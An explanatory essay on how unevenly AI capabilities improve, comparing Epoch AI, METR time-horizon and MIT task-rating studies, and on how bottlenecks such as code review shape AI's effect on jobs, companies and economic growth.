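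Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for K3. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but about 48 of the 57 percentage points gained since K3 remained.

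The simplest interpretation is that hacking depends largely on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do and keep trying after failures. It also practises all of these on ordinary software. Developers may therefore find it very hard to build a model that programs excellently but cannot hack, as the deep view would predict.

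There are other explanations, though. Moonshot removed security material only from the later training, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and more practice with long tasks may have helped it use that knowledge. Ordinary coding data also contain bug reports and discussions of memory errors, which no filter can separate cleanly from security material. Even if the hacking skill did come from programming, the two are closely related, so the result does not show that better programming would help a model understand a photograph or organise a wedding.

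A single general ability also doesn't easily explain why the improvement was so uneven. The score on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, while the hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81%. Under the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, one ability could produce both changes only if the hacking test were about ten times as sensitive to ability as the coding test. That is possible, but it seems more likely that training improved some of the skills used in hacking much more than those the coding test measures.

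### Why all models can share the same gaps

These correlations are consistent with the evidence that models are very uneven compared with people, because a correlation depends only on how models differ from one another. If every model scored 40 points lower on every visual test, the differences between models would stay the same, and so would the correlations.

Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% at telling the time, and 70%, 80% and 90% on a graduate-level chemistry exam. The correlation between the two tests is 1, so a single number is enough to rank the models on both. Yet if adults average 90% at telling the time and 5% in chemistry, all three models are far worse than adults at the first and far better at the second.

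*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* attributes unevenness to a poor correlation between the axis that ranks people and the one that ranks language models. Each group has a common axis from weaker to stronger because human brains resemble one another, and so do language models. People are not a neutral standard either, since a bat would find human eyesight astonishing and human sonar terrible.

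*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found both patterns. Its factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks confirmed a general factor. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also took simple tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a text description along with the image, although the text added no new information.

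Pattern puzzles produced a similar reversal. People got 81% right when the puzzles were shown as pictures and about 44% when they were written as strings of symbols, while models did better with the symbols. The human samples are small and the models are at least a year old, but people and machines clearly struggled with different parts of the same tasks.

An August 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index runs into the same problem when it places people on the scale. Most people score almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both. The extension therefore estimates four abilities for every model and every group of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It puts the best models above all the human groups in scientific knowledge, about level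 with skilled generalists in agentic work, and between average people and experts in abstract puzzles. The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models.

These positions are rough. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the extension has to assume, among other things, that each new model in a family is usually better than the last. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. Its result for abstract puzzles is probably out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3.

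### Tasks that no developer trained for

Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart with a benchmark that measures an unusual skill and that no model has seen in training. In a deep world, generally capable models should also do well on it, so its scores should correlate with the general index about as strongly as a familiar benchmark's do. In a contingent world, the correlation should be close to zero, because nobody has done the work needed to give models the new skill.

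Researchers cannot easily tell whether a task is unfamiliar to a model, because developers keep most of their training data secret. The choice of benchmark could also bias the result, because tests get more attention when the best models do badly on them. And a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks works only once, because developers can then train their next models on similar tasks.

The models in such a test should all come from the same few months, or their release dates could create a correlation, as they did for translation and chess. But this limits the sample, and with only 20 models, scores on two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation stronger than 0.44, positive or negative, about 5% of the time by chance.

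Even if scores on different tests were clearly correlated, the reason might be that the richest developers had bought more of every kind of training. To rule that out, a developer could give one of two copies of a model extra practice in mathematics, then compare the copies on a range of unfamiliar tasks. If the practice helped with unfamiliar physics problems but not with reading a floor plan or planning a party, the developer would also learn how widely mathematical ability applies.

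## Do abilities rise in narrow jumps or across the board?

A new model might suddenly manage a group of tasks that its predecessor nearly always failed, or it might do slightly better at almost everything. The first pattern gives the people who do those tasks much less warning. Test scores that rise together don't show which pattern is occurring in people's work.

Researchers can look for the difference between narrow jumps and across-the-board gains in a success-duration curve, which relates how often a model completes a task to how long the task takes a person. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, describes two shapes. On a steep curve, a model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Each improvement moves the drop-off to longer tasks, and the model quickly goes from failing to succeeding at tasks near it, which is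 the "crashing wave" of the title. On a flat curve, a model does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and each improvement raises its success on all of them a little. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares this to a tide that rises around everyone on a beach.

The usual formula for the curve is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b · log₁₀ T)))

The log-odds of success are *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *T*, where *T* is the time the task takes a person. Log-odds are 0 when the chance of success is 50% and 1.39 when it is 80%. The slope *b* is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long.

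The curve can be steep partly because long tasks often have steps that depend on each other. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of its attempts. At 99.8% per step, it will complete 82%. On a ten-step task, the same improvement only raises the success rate from 90% to 98%. The curve can be much flatter when a mistake affects only part of the work, such as one weak paragraph in a memo.

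### What experienced workers accepted

Mertens and colleagues started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the necessary information. The results so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

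Each example went to five of 41 models, all released between June 2023 and August 2025, and each model had to answer in at most 700 words. The raters lived in the United States, had worked in the occupation for at least six months and did not know that the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 is as good as an average worker's answer and a 9 is better. Mertens and colleagues replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks and other signs of carelessness. They ended up with 60,845 ratings.

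The models succeeded 60% of the time if a score of 7 or more counts as success. They scored 8 or more on 49.7% of answers and 9 on 27%. The fitted curve of success against task length had a slope of −0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. On that curve, the models succeed at 69% of six-minute tasks and 57% of ten-hour ones.

Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers only work that a model can do in writing, since the study left out purely physical tasks. Longer tasks were reliably harder in half of the 22 occupational groups. The other half showed no clear relationship between length and difficulty, though some of those groups had few ratings.

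Newer frontier models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. The slope relating success to task length was −0.27 for models released in 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those released in 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, however, had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

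### How a short doubling time can mean slow progress

Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task frontier models could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That sounds much faster than a gain of 8 to 10 percentage points a year, but on a flat curve the two are the same thing:

1. Twelve months contain 12 / 2.7 = 4.4 doublings, so the tasks become about 22 times as long.
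2. Since log₁₀ 22 = 1.34, tasks that much longer have log-odds lower by 0.27 × 1.34 = 0.36.
3. A year of progress makes up for this, so it must add 0.36 to the log-odds of every task.
4. A 60% success rate has log-odds of 0.41. Adding 0.36 gives 0.77, or a success rate of 68%.

The same doubling time has a very different effect on a steep curve. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that it would succeed 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. These two points give a slope of about −1.9, seven times as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues found. The table applies a year of 2.7-month doublings to both curves.

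| Time the task takes a person | Flat curve, now | Flat curve, a year later | Steep curve, now | Steep curve, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 71% | 66% | 96% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 65% | 23% | 79% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 59% | 4% | 36% |

On ten-hour tasks, the flat curve gains 8 points and the steep one gains 56. (The 100-hour figure for the steep curve is an extrapolation, because METR's longest tasks at the time took about 16 hours.) Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They point out that an almost perfectly flat curve could have an extremely short doubling time even if AI was barely improving.

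A flat curve makes progress broad, but not necessarily slow. If the flat curve gained as much log-odds in a year as the steep one does in the table, tasks with a 60% success rate would reach 95% in that time, whatever their length. The study's more reassuring finding is the pace it measured in 2024 and 2025, though later models may not keep to that pace.

Averages can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 68% could mean that AI has become slightly more reliable at every task, or that it has gone from always failing to always succeeding at 8% of them. Someone who spends most of the day on one of those tasks would see a sudden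 jump in AI's ability to do their work, even if the curve for the whole economy was flat.

### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%. The model itself usually works for much less time. The measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found this to be true of software and reasoning tasks.

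In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields:

| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, using data on Tesla's software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
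| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

If two skills' time horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. For example, after six doublings, horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes become about 107 hours and 2 hours, and the first is still 50 times as long as the second. METR estimated that computer use trailed software by about two years. Driving was falling further behind because its horizon took much longer to double. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was also uneven, because the three measures that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics.

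Videos were an exception to this approach. A longer video doesn't necessarily add steps to the question, so its length is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

METR's more recent figures are for software and AI research. METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

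In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

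The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. For much of 2025, measured progress at the frontier also depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 that take a person between one and four hours.

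METR's curve is also steeper in some places than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady growth in a model's underlying ability could therefore look like a sudden jump in its horizon.

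The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found rapid improvement on similar work. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at under 5% of software tasks that take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded at over 40%. In log-odds, that is at least four times the yearly gain that Mertens and colleagues measured.

### Ten abilities, two years apart

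Task length gives little information about which abilities have improved. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a scheme that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a well-educated adult would score 100%. The table shows the scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

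| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
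| Total | 27% | 57% | +30 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, which favours the view that abilities rise across the board. But the gains were far from equal, and the scores became slightly more uneven as the total doubled, with their standard deviation rising from 2.7 to 3.1. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can't measure how far GPT-5 exceeded that level in mathematics.

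Nobody seems to have published scores for a 2026 model on these ten abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) looked for evidence on GPT-6 Astra and found that researchers had not tested it on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Existing scores suggest which gaps have narrowed since GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0. METR had reported in 2025 that inaccurate mouse clicks caused three quarters of the failures on the original OSWorld, a specific fault that developers could work on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap in on-the-spot reasoning has also narrowed. But the model scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation.

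Long-term memory is still weak, and so is everyday vision, though vision has improved from a very low level. Mollick thinks hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, no longer explain where the best models fall short. If he is right, the retrieval score would now be higher, but he bases this on using the models, not on a test.

Judgement isn't listed separately among the ten abilities. The closest measure of it is METR's new open-ended tasks, on which models did badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kapoor welcomed the addition of such tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

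### Do the datasets disagree about AI?

METR and Mertens and colleagues tested overlapping generations of models, so the models are unlikely to explain most of the difference between their slopes. The two studies are far apart even within computing, which weakens the more plausible explanation that they differ because METR's tasks are mostly about software. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.29 across 5,755 ratings of computer and mathematical work, almost the same as for all occupations together. They put METR's slope at −1.08. METR's own average for individual models works out at about −2.0, and the −1.08 is probably shallower because pooling strong and weak models flattens a curve.

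Random error explains little of the difference in slope. Workers only estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope of −1.08. If GPT-5's steep curve applied to these tasks, raters would have to reach the wrong verdict about 41% of the time to make it look as flat as it does, close to the 50% expected from guessing. METR's steep slope doesn't come from its very short tasks either, since it was still −0.99 without them.

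The form of the tasks is a better explanation. A METR agent may have to find a bug, fix it and discover that the fix has exposed another, and a test then checks whether the program works. In the MIT study, a model reads a 150-word description and writes one answer. The description leaves out much of what makes a ten-hour job long, such as finding the right files, asking colleagues and correcting earlier mistakes, so long jobs may resemble short ones much more in the study than they do at work.

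The raters also judged the work only by reading it, without running the code, carrying out the plan or waiting to see whether the advice was good. A worker can spot most faults in a short email, but may miss a mistake in the summary of a week's analysis. That would make models look better than they are, especially on long tasks. METR's tests have a similar weakness, because agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

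Both curves can therefore be accurate for their own kind of task. METR would not calculate a time horizon for the work in the MIT study, because it excludes fields where doubling a task's length changes the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. For the MIT tasks, the change is about 0.08. For the same reason, the doubling times of 2.7 and 3.6 months are not comparable. As companies give agents access to files and let them work for days, more office work may resemble METR's tasks, with long stretches of failure followed by rapid success.

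METR's curves of model success against task length may be getting flatter. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that by Claude Opus 4.5, model performance fell with task length about as gradually as human performance does, though it describes the trend as noisy. METR had seen something similar on a set of science questions, where the time humans needed stopped predicting model success once models answered most of the questions correctly. A curve could be steep while models are learning a kind of work and flatten once only a few odd failures remain.

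The narrow range of success rates across occupations is weaker evidence of evenness than it looks. GPT-4 had already filtered out 37% of the O\*NET tasks because a language model would save too little time on them. Many were physical, but the filter would also remove written work if GPT-4 predicted that AI would be useless for it. The study can therefore show broad improvement on tasks that suit AI, but not how many tasks do.

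Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks in their data, depending on task length, or 78% to 91% if the answer has to be better than an average worker's. They call these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow, but developments since August 2025, when the last models they tested came out, make that description doubtful. At the pace they measured, success on 90-minute tasks would rise from 70% in late 2025 to 90% in 2029. METR estimated that the pace doubled at Anthropic for well-defined tasks. If that doubling also applied to ordinary written work, success on 90-minute tasks would reach 90% in 2027.

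## How uneven skill at tasks changes whole jobs and organisations

An AI system that could complete 90% of the tasks in an occupation would not produce 90% of the occupation's output. Most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to carry out together, as the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a 2026 book discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has risen. Besides reading a scan, radiologists check it against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain the result and sign the report. The case shows that skill at the central task of a job may not be enough to replace the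 people who do the job, but it doesn't prove that AI helped radiologists, because an ageing population accounts for part of the demand.

### The slowest step and the weakest step

A bottleneck task limits the output of a whole job however fast the other tasks become. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the working hours instant, the most a worker can produce, compared with before, is:

maximum output = 1 / (1 − f)

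Suppose a report takes ten hours and AI can do six hours of that work instantly. Each report still takes four hours, so output can rise to at most 2.5 times its previous level. If AI can do nine of the ten hours of work instantly, output can rise tenfold.

Checking the AI's work lowers both figures. If checking takes a third of the time saved, the first report needs 4 + 2 = 6 hours, and output rises to 1.67 times its original level. The second needs 1 + 3 = 4 hours, so output rises to 2.5 times its original level instead of ten. Checking therefore reduces the gain most where AI does the largest share of the work. The formula also holds only if the worker can spend every freed hour on the remaining steps and customers want more reports.

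A weak step also limits the quality of the whole job. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, its chance of success is the product of the ten success rates. With nine steps at 99.9% and one at 50%, that chance is about 50% (0.999⁹ × 0.5). Making the nine strong steps perfect would add less than half a percentage point, while raising the weak step to 95% would increase the job's chance of success to about 94%.

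Mollick, in One Useful Thing, uses similar reasoning to explain why AI can suddenly become more useful. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the single technical or social problem that often stalled the growth of electrical systems. Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models could already summarise a book well, but they built slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator in late 2025, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and a whole category of work improved at once.

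A jump like this happens only when the other steps are already reliable. If two steps each succeed 50% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 25% of the time, and raising one of them to 95% still leaves the job failing more often than not. These jumps are hard to predict because repeated failure looks much the same from outside whether it comes from one weakness or several.

When AI does one step badly, people can also fix it, so that the step slows the work instead of ruining it. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical evidence) in two days. Traditional methods would have taken about twelve work-years. The model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone who knew how medical research works still had to deal with them.

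### When freed time improves the remaining work

The arithmetic so far treats the human steps as fixed. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens when automation gives a worker more time for them. In their model the qualities of the tasks multiply, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among whichever tasks machines don't do. The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one weak link reduces the value of everything else. (An O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.)

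In a simple example, a worker has nine hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Spending three hours on each task gives an output of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine takes over one task and only matches the worker's quality of 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two, and output more than doubles to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 60.75.

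The value of automating one task therefore depends on what else the firm automates. Suppose each machine costs as much as 90 units of output. At a machine quality of 5, one machine raises output from 27 to 101, a gain of 74, which doesn't cover its cost. Two machines raise output to 225, a gain of 198, which covers the cost of both. If machine quality improves gradually, the firm buys nothing until quality reaches about 4.8 and then buys two machines at once, so gradual technical progress can change a job abruptly.

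The example assumes that quality keeps rising with attention, which is optimistic. A lawyer may plan a case much better with four hours than with two, but a fortieth hour probably adds little. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that, where extra attention does help, the usual measures of occupational exposure overstate displacement because they add up the risk to each task as if the tasks were separate.

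### Complement or replacement?

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that a very uneven system would mostly complement workers, because people keep an advantage wherever it is weak. Under the same hypothesis, a more even system might affect jobs little until it offered better value than human labour, and could then replace workers quickly and on a large scale.

The three-task job gives a way to examine this. Let machines do two tasks at quality *m*, while the worker spends all nine hours on the third, which a machine could do at quality *p*. Leaving aside the cost of machines, the worker adds:

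worker's contribution = 9m² − p·m² = m² · (9 − p)

| Machine quality on the two automated tasks | Machine quality on the last task | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | Worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 5 | 0 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 5 | 5 | 225 | 125 | 100 |
| 5 | 8 | 225 | 200 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 225 | 225 | 0 |

The worker becomes more valuable as the peaks improve and less valuable as the gap narrows, which fits the hypothesis. Replacement could also be sudden. A firm that pays the worker the equivalent of 60 units saves money by doing without the worker only after *p* reaches 6.6. If many firms use the same model, they may all reach that point at about the same time.

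But a system's unevenness across all tasks matters much less than its unevenness within a particular job. Waymo's software can only drive, yet it completely replaces the driver on the streets it serves. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with reasonable general competence and strong abilities in the right areas could replace workers in some sectors early. They propose comparing systems' capability profiles with governments' classifications of work.

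### Better pay or low-paid checking

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans examines when that would leave people with a better job and when it would leave fewer people with a job.

The number of people a profession employs depends partly on demand for its work. If each lawyer can do ten times as much, law firms need as many lawyers as before only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If clients buy three times as much, firms need 30% as many lawyers.

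Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish tasks that need specialised knowledge from those that don't. When software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and deals with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages can rise even as employment falls. When a machine does the most expert part of a job, such as a difficult diagnosis, more people qualify for what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall.

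The expertise needed to check AI's work depends on the task. Checking a legal argument may require as much knowledge as writing one, and that knowledge stays scarce, whereas many people could confirm that a form is complete. Low-paid checking is therefore most likely where AI does the expert work and errors are easy to see. It is worse when a check is difficult but the employer treats it as a formality, because pay may fall and errors may get through.

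Employers can also redraw jobs. Gans imagines a hospital in which AI reads the images. The hospital could give radiologists a broader role, advising other doctors and supervising the AI, or split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the model. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models this choice formally and finds that changes in a job's wage follow changes in its most expert task, provided the market price of expertise stays the same. It also finds that protecting a senior job from being broken up can eliminate the junior role that used to do the automated task, a loss that a study of senior workers alone would miss.

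### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply the same logic to economic growth. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output Y depends on the output of every task. A simple form of their equation is:

Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, however much of the other tasks gets done. With σ = 0.5, the equation becomes Y = 1 / (Σ 1/Yᵢ). If two tasks each have an output of 2, total output is 1. Making one task's output infinite only doubles the total, just as a worker's output doubles when the work that fills half of their hours becomes instant.

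Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% if it did just what software does now. It would raise GDP much more if it took over tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from machines taking over people's tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

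In the simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links (the national equivalent of Mollick's last gap) disappear.

The dates are less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they describe as "heroic". Projecting the historical pattern forward also assumes that no AI system will remove most of the weak links within a few years, although many AI developers expect one to. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the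 two groups to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is very strong at it and software companies record almost every step. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main program.

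*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This separates the effect of AI from anything that affected the whole company, as long as both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

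Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. Only a small part of that increase came when developers started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet started gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI very probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

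The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was statistically unclear. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

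Review became the bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up mainly by automating the checks:

- The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

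Because volume had tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it is little help in judging whether code that works today will be hard to maintain or has faults that nobody has found. The company removed much of the delay by accepting less human review, and any resulting problems may take years to appear.

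### From lines of code to finished software

The company's figures cover work only as far as code changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the work further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were privately using AI.

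They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work alone. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
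| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

Part of the steep fall from lines to files may simply reflect wordier code. The fall from pull requests to projects and releases is more informative, because people still review the changes, combine them and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If human effort at the next stage stays fixed, even unlimited AI output can raise that stage's output only by a factor of:

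(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in what it receives. With θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.4^(−1/3) ≈ 1.36, a gain of 36%. A company can raise that limit by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, or by improving the tools for later stages.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

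The study is observational, so developers may have adopted a tool just when they were about to work harder. Two comparisons make this unlikely to explain the result. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features showed no lasting rise in commits. Commits rose 23% among those who adopted Docker, an ordinary programming tool, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside a developer. A more serious problem is that the number of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. If AI lets a developer put three new features into each version instead of one, users get more but the number of releases stays the same. The marketplace data partly address this, but they leave out the software that companies build for themselves.

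The two studies differ on why gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose as developers used AI more, but couldn't separate the effect of greater use from that of improving models. Demirer et al. found that output among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off, then climbed sharply when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, arrived. Early users of autocomplete, whose model hardly changed during the period studied, showed no later rise. This suggests that better models contributed more to the gains than practice did, at least for individual programmers.

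### Do organisations set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast models improve. They call AI "normal", as they do electricity and the internet, because they think people should expect it to spread through society as other powerful technologies have, and should not think of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

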